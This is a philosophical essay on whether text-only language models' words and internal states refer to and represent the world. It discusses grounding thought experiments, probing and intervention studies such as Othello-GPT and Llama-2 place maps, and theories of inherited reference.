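O does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in similar exchanges. When a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, O has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

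Current language models answer pleas like A's sensibly, so the failure in the story is no longer a good guide to what such systems can do. This doesn't directly refute Bender and Koller's claim that no amount of text would be enough, because they exempt systems whose training data also includes information about meaning, and the human rankings used in fine-tuning arguably provide some. The field was split even before today's chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

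O has causal links to the islands. Real coconuts led A and B to send the messages he learned from, and once he has cut the cable, a real bear causes A's plea. But he has no way to check a word against a thing. Bender and Koller say that if someone put several objects in front of him, he couldn't pick out the one that a word refers to. This is a demanding test for representation, since a historian can think about Aristotle without being able to pick him out of a crowd.

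Another of their examples suggests that eyes alone wouldn't help O. They imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture, because it would never have learned which things "dog" applies to. If they are right, adding a visual system to a language model can ground its words only if something connects the images to the text.

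### Words without their referents

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) extends the octopus thought experiment to a model's internal states. Williams calls the resulting problem the *text-boundedness* challenge. If a model's inputs, outputs and training all consist of text, apart from some human feedback, it is hard to see how its states could represent anything except text.

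One reply is that the links are indirect. A state might correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with the presence of coconuts near the speaker. Williams doesn't rule this out but points to a large obstacle: people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional. Consider four sentences:

- The Seine has flooded the quays.
- The Seine has not flooded the quays.
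- The Seine flooded the quays in 1910.
- In chapter two, the Seine floods the quays.

Only one of the four sentences reports a present flood, though all of them contain "Seine", "quays" and a form of "flood". A state that responded only to those words would be a very poor flood detector. A state that also responded to "not", "in 1910" and "in chapter two" would do much better, at least when writers are honest and well informed, but it would then be tracking the meaning of the whole sentence. Any connection between the model and this morning's flood therefore depends on the model's capacity to handle meaning, which Bender and Koller dispute.

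The obstacle is smaller for general facts. "Paris" appears near "Seine" in many texts, whether or not the author is in Paris. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough model of geography and social relations. So text can contain much information about how the world is arranged even if most of its words occur far from the things they refer to.

That leads to a second worry in Williams's paper, that the model may be following patterns in language that happen to resemble patterns in the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. The model still names Warsaw as the capital. This answer is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict what people would write, since most people would still write "Warsaw". Whether the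 answer counts as an error therefore depends on what the model's state is supposed to track.

### Whether text is a medium or a report

In the published abstract *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Cameron Yetman (2025) gives the most direct argument that text could play the part that light plays in vision. Perceivers access the world through light waves, pressure waves and airborne chemicals, which are *sources of perceptual signal* for creatures suitably receptive to them. Yetman argues that human text carries enough information about the world to be another such source, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. Yetman concludes that a system can solve the symbol grounding problem with text as its only input, but adds that the two premises don't entail that language models are perceivers.

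The caveat matters for anyone who applies Burge's criterion, because Yetman's list includes airborne chemicals, while Burge places human smell below the threshold for perception. So a system can receive a perceptual signal in Yetman's sense and still only register it.

We can test the comparison with light by asking what happens when the author gets things wrong. A submarine captain might look through a periscope and call out what he sees to an officer behind him. If he fails to notice a ship, the officer hears nothing about it, though anyone else who looked through the eyepiece could still see it. If he mistakes a cloud for a ship, the officer hears "ship". The light that reaches the eye through the periscope depends on the scene, regardless of what anybody believes about it, but the words that reach the officer depend on what the captain believes and is willing to share.

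Most text, like the captain's call, reports what someone believes. If the woman in Paris mistakes a wet road for a flood, the model receives a sentence about a flood. The exceptions are texts whose content doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as a log that a river gauge writes automatically. The numbers in the log change with the water level, as the periscope's image changes with the scene, so a model that reads them is closer to using an instrument than to hearing a report.

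*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) supports the comparison with a report in a different way, by describing language as a kind of codebook. Text contains the entries and the relations between them, but the content of each entry is in the receiver and comes from the receiver's senses. A model without sensors has to infer that content from neighbouring entries. This is a plausible account of how people understand reports. But using it to argue that a text-only model can't represent the world would assume that content has to come from the receiver's own senses, as the individual reading of Burge's criterion does.

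Burge's description of perceptual systems also counts against treating reading as seeing. Each perceptual system represents a fairly small range of attributes, such as shape, brightness and colour. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that representing something *as* a piano or a teacup takes capacities beyond the perceptual system proper. Text is not limited in this way and, as one would expect of a report, can describe pianos, capital cities, inflation or last year's elections with equal ease.

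### A constancy test for text

Even if reading isn't perceiving, we can still ask whether a model's state follows the thing a text refers to or only the words. The test has the same structure as the frog experiments. Take a set of prompts, each containing an expression that refers to something. Let *r*(*p*) be what the expression refers to in prompt *p*, and let *s*(*p*) be the value that a probe reads from the model's activity just after that expression. The state has a constancy for text if it meets two conditions:

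- **Same referent, different wording.** If *r*(*p*₁) = *r*(*p*₂), then *s*(*p*₁) ≈ *s*(*p*₂), even when the prompts use different words or different languages.
- **Same wording, different referent.** If the expression is the same but *r*(*p*₁) ≠ *r*(*p*₂), then *s*(*p*₁) and *s*(*p*₂) differ as the referents do.

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to read longitude. The table compares two hypothetical states, one tied to the English word "Paris" and one that tracks the city itself.

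| Expression | Correct longitude | State tied to the word | State that follows the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | about 2° east | 2° east | 2° east |
| "París" (in a Spanish sentence) | about 2° east | no reliable value | 2° east |
| "the French capital" | about 2° east | no reliable value | 2° east |
| "Paris, Texas" | about 96° west | 2° east | 96° west |

The last row resembles the case of the two surfaces that both send 80 units of light to the eye. The word "Paris" is the ambiguous signal, and "Texas", like the white card, gives information about the setting. In a standard next-token model, a token's vector can't use information from later tokens, so the researcher has to take the reading after "Texas" or mention Texas earlier in the prompt.

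If the setting provides no clue, the state can't follow the referent. When a Texan types only "I grew up in Paris", the probe will probably read 2° east, which is wrong by 98 degrees. The anchoring rule fails similarly when someone removes the white card. Such predictable errors are good evidence about how the system works. Williams's Polish example is similar, because nothing in the prompt or the training data indicates that the capital has moved.

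A reading may also fall between the two cities. Halfway between 2° east and 96° west is 47° west, which is in the Atlantic at those latitudes. Human vision often produces similar compromises, so an intermediate reading wouldn't prove that the model lacks a constancy, but it would suggest that the word still strongly influences the reading.

A pass could reflect only individual words in the prompt, and the researcher has to rule this out. The probe might read 96° west just because "Texas" appears, in which case it would also give the wrong longitude for "not the Paris in Texas but the one on the Seine". It might read 2° east for "the French capital" because of the word "French". Testing it on "the capital of French Guiana" would expose that shortcut, because Cayenne is at about 52° west. Li and colleagues also recommend checking whether an equally simple probe can read the same information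 directly from the input data. If it can, the network may have done no interesting processing to produce it.

### Passing the test without perceiving

If a model passes with all these controls, its state tracks the city through large changes in the tokens, as a visual constancy tracks a table through large changes in the light. But a person in Toronto with her eyes shut could pass the same test if a friend read the four expressions aloud and she knew a little Spanish and some geography. She would think of the right city each time, but she would be perceiving her friend's voice, not Paris.

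She passes because she knows what the expressions mean and which city is the capital of France. A visual system needs no such knowledge to represent a table from the light it receives. Passing the text test may therefore show only that the model understands what the text means.

"Sherlock Holmes", "the detective at 221B Baker Street" and "Dr Watson's flatmate" all pick out the same fictional character, and a good reader's state would stay the same across the three. But Holmes doesn't exist, so he can't be the distal cause of that state. So even if a system is as stable across wordings as the test requires, that doesn't establish that there is a distal cause.

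A further test is to give the model a false sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome", and read from its internal state the longitude it assigns to the tower. A value near Rome's longitude, about 12° east, would mean that the state follows the sentence, while one near 2° east, the tower's actual longitude, would mean that it follows what the model learned in training. The second result would be more interesting for objective representation, because the state would represent the tower's location correctly despite the false prompt. It still wouldn't be perception, since nothing in the prompt depends on where the tower now stands.

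## Testing whether a text-only model's internal states track the world

A text-only model might have an internal state that tracks a city across changes of wording without that state affecting what the model writes. A full test has four steps. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has an internal state for longitude.

1. Decode longitude from the model's activity with a probe, and test the probe on cities outside its training set. A good score rules out that the information is missing.
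2. Intervene on the activity so that the probe reads a different longitude. If the output changes, the model doesn't simply ignore that part of its activity.
3. Compare the new output with a prediction made beforehand. After the researcher moves Lisbon's reading to 140° east, the model should place Lisbon east of Rome. Random damage to a network also changes its output, but rarely in the predicted direction.
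4. Examine mistakes that the model makes without interference. If it wrongly places Naples west of Rome, the probe should misread the longitude of at least one of the two. If both readings are right, the mistake arose somewhere else.

The fourth step is closest to Burge's concerns, because a representation can be inaccurate. Researchers also leave it out more often than any other step.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes conditions that cover much of the same ground. An internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if *R* carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. The first one is easy to meet. It requires only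 that the mutual information be above zero:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*)

Here *H* is entropy, the average surprise of learning a variable's value. Suppose half the cities in a set lie east of Greenwich and half west, and *R* takes one value for eastern cities and another for western ones. Then *H*(*R*) is 1 bit, *H*(*R* | *z*) is 0, and *R* carries 1 bit of information about the hemisphere *z*. But if writers use British spelling for all the eastern cities and American spelling for all the western ones, *R* also carries 1 bit about spelling. The other three conditions are needed to determine whether *R* represents hemisphere or spelling.

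Yetman argues that memorisation and table look-up can't explain some of what language models do, and concludes that representations partly drive their behaviour. This is plausible, and the experiments below support it. But Yetman doesn't take a position on whether these representations are about the world or only about text, so an assessor could accept the argument and still not know whether a model represents, for example, the Seine.

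### A board that the model never receives

The best-known experiment to get through the first three steps uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3" and "D6", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

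One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate on games it hadn't seen was 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of that activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Slightly more complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, so most of this accuracy depends on what the model learned.

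Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which switches every turn. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for up to 99.6% of them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that the probe read one square differently. They then counted how many of the model's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves those predictions missed. As a baseline, they compared the model's original predictions with the altered board.

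| Test positions | Average errors, no intervention | Average errors, after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is more impressive, because no game in the training data could have produced those boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. Their edits averaged 0.10 errors when changing a disc's owner and 0.02 when erasing a disc.

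Othello-GPT also does well on something like the constancy test for text. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a disc placed at E6 may change colour several times after the token "E6" appears. An internal state that correctly represents nearly every square must track the board through these changes. But the state represents whether each disc belongs to the player who moves next, so how it represents a disc that nobody flips still changes after every move.

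The board state doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the model often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But interventions on the board state still worked in these endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses several mechanisms side by side.

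Another version of Othello-GPT, trained on championship games, is better suited to the fourth step because its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time, which gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study. If these illegal moves would usually be legal on the mistaken board that the probe reads, the model is misrepresenting the board.

Othello is less helpful for studying underdetermination because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas light from a table doesn't determine the table's shape. Othello-GPT has to compute the board, but it never has to choose between boards that would give it the same input. A program also generated the random games, so their tokens didn't record moves of physical discs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats training on Othello games as further support for the idea that a language model can function as a world model.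 This seems right about the world of the game, but the game is an abstract system, more like arithmetic than like physical places such as rivers and cities.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, a family of text-only models from 2023, and trained linear probes on the activity at the last token of each name. They scored the probes with *R*²:

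*R*² = 1 − Σ(true value − prediction)² / Σ(true value − average)²

An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, *R*² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, and only 0.36 for the coordinates of places within New York City.

Some tests varied the wording. Placing a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little or no difference to the score. Writing the name in capitals lowered it, and putting ten random tokens in front lowered it more. So the state stays stable under some changes in the input but is easier to disturb than a good perceptual constancy would be. These tests all keep the name itself. A harder test would replace "Paris" with a description or a name in another language.

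A probe can achieve a high *R*² even when the model's internal state encodes only a crude map. If the state for each of four cities only distinguishes France from Japan, the best a probe can do is give each city the average longitude of its country.

| City | True longitude | Prediction from country alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brest | −4° | 2° |
| Strasbourg | 8° | 2° |
| Fukuoka | 130° | 135.5° |
| Sapporo | 141° | 135.5° |

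The squared errors add up to 132.5, and the squared distances from the overall average of 68.75° add up to about 17,955. This gives an *R*² of about 0.99, even though the state contains no information about whether Brest is west of Strasbourg. The probe learned where France and Japan are from the coordinates the researcher supplied.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this danger and tested probes on countries excluded from the probes' training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the error for the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features, and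 concede that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons that follow location or date, and used basic interventions to check that the model uses these neurons. Williams describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues intervened more directly on two other language models. When they pushed the models' activity away from the values that matched a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activity towards those values helped only a little. This suggests that the models use whatever the probe found, but information about which country a city is in would explain the result just as well as coordinates would, since the question was about countries.

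### How much of the map is already in word associations

If text statistics alone contain a map, a probe might find one in almost any system trained on text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without using a language model, and trained the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. A second comparison used static vectors for Wikipedia articles. Each of these vectors belongs to one place or person, which avoids confusion between things with the same name.

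| Representation | *R*², latitude / longitude | *R*², year of death | Median error, places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

These figures cover only places and people that have an article vector. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already matched each one to the correct referent, such as the right Paris, while Llama-2 has to infer the referent from the name. The figures still show that fixed word associations can support most of the decoding once the referent is known.

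The associations are mundane. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places are closer to American university names. Such clues help identify a country or region but are little help in locating a town within it. Llama-2's advantage also came mostly from better sorting by country and century. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the test places.

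One of Barenholtz's results favours the language model. He removed everything in Llama-2's activity that a linear method could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions still correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53. Removing whatever the remainder shared with static word vectors lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 has some finer geographical order that averaged word vectors don't explain. Richer word associations might still explain this order, and larger models might have more of it.

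Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how text produces such structures. Their simplest example is the calendar. "Ski" appears more often in text about winter and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose each word *i* has a time of year *tᵢ* when people use it most. The chance of finding two words near each other is then

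*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*)]

where *K* depends only on the gap between their seasons. January and February go together about as often as June and July, relative to how common each word is. A table of associations with this symmetry breaks down into waves, and the slowest pair of waves gives month number *m* these coordinates, up to scale:

(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12))

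The twelve months therefore lie on a circle. January and February are about 0.52 apart, and January and July are 2 apart, the full diameter. The same reasoning gives a curved line for historical years and a rough map for places. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in simple word vectors and in large language models. When they removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia, word vectors of moderate size still put the months in a circle, because many other words vary with the seasons and together carry enough information to restore the order.

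This explanation makes the map less surprising, but it doesn't show that the map represents only text. In the mathematical model, the season is a hidden cause that affects which words people write, and a system that recovers it from those words has recovered something about the world. Human vision also uses statistical regularities to infer tables from light. But the hidden cause may be the season people are writing about, which isn't always the season they are in. A model that treats December as wintry because most English text does would be wrong about December in Sydney.

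"May" can be a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues show that when a prompt makes clear which is meant, a language model's states for the months become more circular from layer to layer. Static vectors can't do this because they give "May" one fixed value. The later layers use context to determine what an ambiguous token means, as the second condition of the constancy test requires, although this evidence concerns only one word.

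### Colour terms and the other senses

Studies of colour test whether text conveys how things look. Williams describes how Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three text-only models prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", then compared distances between the resulting internal states with distances between the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colour as people perceive it. The match was modest but statistically significant. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, although the models had never processed an image.

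Patel and Pavlick (2022) used prompts to study colours and directions. According to Wang and colleagues, text-only models could generalise concepts such as "left" and "right" well enough to reason about navigation. This is evidence that the models have a usable system of relations. But a person who had learned only that left is the opposite of right, and that two left turns reverse a traveller's direction, could do much of the same reasoning without knowing which side is which.

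The colour match supports even less on its own. CIELAB describes how colours look to people, so a state that matches it could follow the colours themselves, people's judgements of them, or the ways people use colour words. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model uses the match. If moving the state for "olive" towards "turquoise" changed the model's answers about which paints to mix and which fabrics would clash, the case would be stronger, but this still wouldn't show which of the three the state follows.

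Text seems to convey some aspects of concepts much better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The ratings covered, for example, how arousing a word is and how much people experience what it names, such as a flower, by smell or with the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each kind of rating, the study tested whether a model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another.

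| Model | Non-sensorimotor (7) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts the dimensions on which the researchers found no significant shortfall. Neither text-only model reached the human benchmark on any sensory or motor dimension. Training on images was associated with closer agreement on visual dimensions, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the images. All four models are also several generations old.

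These results come from written ratings, not internal states, and they concern human experience of flowers more than flowers themselves. A botanist born without a sense of smell might badly misjudge how strongly people associate lilies with scent and still know where lilies grow. Sensory ratings, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence about whether a model represents places, dates or species.

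Telling text-only models to "see" brings out more of what text conveys about the senses. Wang and colleagues did this with captions of pictures. They compared a language model with a vision network by finding each caption's nearest neighbours in the language model and the matching picture's nearest neighbours in the vision network. The score for each item is the fraction of neighbours that coincide, so three out of ten gives 0.3.

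The instruction to "see" raised this score only after the model wrote a continuation. Without the instruction, the model continued the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" by writing about the dish's supposed origins, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard. With the instruction, it described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods. Deleting the sensory words from the continuations lowered the match. Adding ten random visual words to the captions also lowered it, so the sensory words have to suit the scene. On 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures the model knew only from captions, the instruction raised the model's score from 64.78 to 67.14.

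That small but useful gain shows that training on text can supply knowledge of how a dish usually looks. But nothing shows that the state tracks the plate in the photograph. If the cook left out the shrimp and the caption didn't mention it, the model would have no way to detect the omission, and a description of shrimp would make its state less accurate.

### Why a structural match has to do some work

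Maps, circles and colour spaces are all structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states preserve relations among things outside, as distances on a street map preserve distances between streets. Many philosophers think such a match can help make something a representation, but matches are easy to find. Suppose a model produces three states with the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for Lisbon, Rome and Tokyo. Their order matches the order of the cities from west to east, but also by population and alphabetically. The match alone is therefore no reason to say the states are about longitude.

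Williams therefore argues that a match counts only if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. The hues of the neurons in someone's brain might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. A frog's brain might use the distances between its internal states, and these might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

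There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Williams describes work by Merullo and colleagues (2024), who extracted the vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism can't be quite that simple. But unlike the hue of a neuron, the relation between the vectors for a country and its capital seems to affect the output.

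The second requirement is harder to test because two structures could explain the model's success. One is the relation between countries and their capitals, and the other is the relation between words that often appear together. They usually agree, but "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting the internal states to match each structure in turn and seeing which adjustment helps the model more. If it is the closer match to the real capitals, the model exploits the match between its internal states and the world.

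What counts as helping depends on the model's task, as in the example of Poland's capital. For a base model, the researcher should measure whether the right tokens become more probable, and for a model trained on human rankings to answer truthfully, whether more of its answers are true. Williams points out that even a pure text predictor might represent the facts while computing its prediction. A false output therefore doesn't show that the internal state was false, since a model continuing a text by someone with poor geography might first represent the real capital and then predict a wrong one.

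Yetman rejects the link between representation and success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. On this view, robust failure can reveal a representation just as well as robust success. This seems right about individual failures, and it makes the fourth step more valuable, because a predictable pattern of errors can then be evidence for a map. But it is less clear that the paper would be a map of Toronto if nobody had ever used it, or anything like it, to find a street.

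### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can also perform well while its output implies an impossible world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those turns, it contained streets that don't exist and couldn't fit into the real city. The networks also performed worse when they forced detours.

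This is close to a failed constancy test. Two taxis at the same junction with the same destination have the same legal turns ahead of them, even if they arrived by different routes. If a network allows a turn after one route but rules it out after the other, its predictions depend partly on the tokens that describe the route and not only on the junction.

The result is strong evidence against a single, complete street map that governs every prediction, but weaker evidence against partial maps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by internal states rather than behaviour, and point out that a program with a look-up table could predict every next board in noughts and crosses without any model of the game. A network could also predict badly despite having a partial model. It might have a decent map of some neighbourhoods and rely on shortcuts elsewhere, or use both at once, as Othello-GPT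 appears to do in endgames. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call such limited models "local" and suspect that general-purpose systems contain nothing more complete. To find out whether the taxi networks had local maps, a researcher would have to probe and intervene on their internal states, because bad directions alone don't show how a network produced them.

### Separating the world from its correlates in text

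Othello-GPT is the only clear case here of an internal state that tracks something beyond the tokens and controls the output as predicted, but what it tracks is a formal game board. The place and date probes mostly recover country and century, which the model could also get from word associations. The best sign of more than word association is Llama-2's finer ordering of places within countries. The colour and sensory-prompting results show a structural match, but not which structure the model uses.

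More probes of the same kind won't show whether a model's internal states track the world or just the text, as long as the two agree. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and associated words would suggest. Three possible cases are below.

| Case | What word associations may favour | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude of Stanley, in the Falkland Islands | About 50° north, because of British names and institutions | About 52° south |
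| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra |
| Season in Sydney in December | Winter | Summer |

A researcher would need hundreds of such cases and would have to measure the associations rather than guess them, since text about Stanley also mentions penguins and the South Atlantic. Static vectors provide that measurement. If a model's state gives the correct value where the static vectors give the wrong one, averaged word associations can't explain the correct value.

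Next, the researcher can take the internal state that appears to encode Stanley's latitude and change it from 52° south to 52° north. This should change what the model writes about the month with the longest days, the direction of the noon sun and the distance to London. If only the answer about latitude changes, the researcher has probably found a state tied to one familiar sentence. If all the answers change together, even when the question is in Spanish or calls Stanley "the Falklands' capital", the state functions as a representation of Stanley's location.

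Finally, the researcher should collect the model's own mistakes about places and read the internal state behind each one. Suppose the model wrongly writes that Stanley has its longest days in June. If the state encodes 52° north, the model has misrepresented where Stanley is, and that latitude should also predict its mistakes about the noon sun. If the state encodes 52° south, the model has the right latitude and the error arose later in its processing.

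## Deciding whether a model can inherit content from human text

Suppose a text-only model writes that Stanley, in the Falkland Islands, has its longest days in December. The word "Stanley" may refer to the town because the model learned it from people who used it for that town. The model may also have an internal state that represents the town. Either would be *inherited content*, content that a model's words or states have because they derive from people who were in contact with the world. But whether the word refers to the town and whether an internal state represents it are separate questions, and people often take evidence about one as evidence about the other.

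The word "Stanley" in a printed guidebook refers to the town because the author used it that way, but the book has no internal states that track anything. A frog has no words, yet its internal states may represent the size of a fly.

| | Do its words refer? | Do its internal states represent? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidebook to the Falklands | Yes | No, it has none |
| Frog | It has no words | Yes, if its size constancy meets Burge's criterion |
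| Random letter generator that happens to print "Stanley" | No | No |
| Text-only model | Disputed | Disputed |

Objective representation, as Burge understands it, concerns the right-hand column. If the model's words refer but the model itself doesn't, its true sentences are like those in the guidebook and don't show that the model represents anything.

### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

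On an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker attaches to it. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* adapts an argument against this view by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In Koch's version, Martha lives in an isolated community and has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask whether Obama is still alive, and her question is about him, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

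On Kripke's alternative account, someone first fixes a name's reference, either with the bearer present, as when parents name a baby, or by stipulating that the name refers to whatever fits a certain description. The name then passes along a chain of speakers. A man who has heard of Richard Feynman but can't tell him from another physicist still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. On this view, Martha also refers to Obama, although she would fail the test that Bender and Koller set their octopus.

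Kripke thinks, however, that people who learn a name join the chain only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to call a pet aardvark by that name hasn't joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. If language models have no intentions, it is hard to see how they could join such a chain. The philosopher Mallory, whom Koch quotes, makes this objection, arguing that a chatbot's output isn't tied to its training text by any intention of the machine's to repeat a name.

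### Whether design can replace an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that models can inherit reference from their training data, as people do from other speakers. According to Koch, they leave open whether this requires an intention. Koch argues that it doesn't, while assuming that language models have no mental states.

Koch doesn't require speakers to intend to use a name as others do each time they use it, because people mostly use names automatically. It is enough that the speaker doesn't intend to use the name differently, and a system without intentions trivially meets that condition. Learning the name is more demanding, because something has to tie the learner's later use to other people's earlier use. An intention creates this link in people, but Koch argues that a language model's design can create it instead, because developers build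 the model to use words as its training text does.

Koch thinks a language model's design guarantees that it continues the use of names in its training text. This seems too strong, because a chatbot will call an imaginary aardvark Napoleon if a user asks it to. But Koch's argument only requires that the model continue that use by default. The model's "Napoleon" continues the use in its training text unless a user changes it, in which case the new use comes from that user. Pepp also defends reference without intentions in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025).

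Koch's conclusion is only about what the names in the text refer to. He doesn't argue that the model itself means anyone by them, so his argument could hold for a model that is still like the guidebook.

On the other side, *Meaning by Courtesy* (Ostertag 2023) treats the apparent content of such text as an illusion. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye 2025) uses ambiguity to argue for a similar conclusion. In one of its examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention helps determine what "bat" means here.

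In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. When a person writes this, their intention settles which meaning is correct. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model without intentions writes it, nothing settles the meaning and the model hasn't said anything. They extend the point to all language, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else, and a speaker's intention has to connect it to one set of conventions. They accept that a model's output seems meaningful and that people can still learn truths from it.

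This is a difficulty for Koch. A training corpus uses "bat" for both kinds of bat, so following the corpus's usage doesn't determine which kind a model's word refers to. But something other than an intention might determine this. Language models have internal states that distinguish "May" the month from "may" the verb in context, and a similar state might distinguish the two kinds of bat. If that state also led the model to continue with "It flapped its wings", it would do part of what Sita's intention does. Whether it would count as an intention is a further question. This reply depends on the model's internal states, so a defender who uses it can no longer treat the model as a mere guidebook.

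### Borrowed meaning and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take the comparison with books seriously in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that a model, like a photocopier or a printing press, passes on content that people created and cannot create any of its own. They argue that this view is compatible with models writing new sentences, because new text can inherit its meaning from old text. For example, a crude program could turn "Stanley is south of Lima" into "Stanley is south of London" by swapping one name. People gave every part of the second sentence its meaning, even if nobody had written it before.

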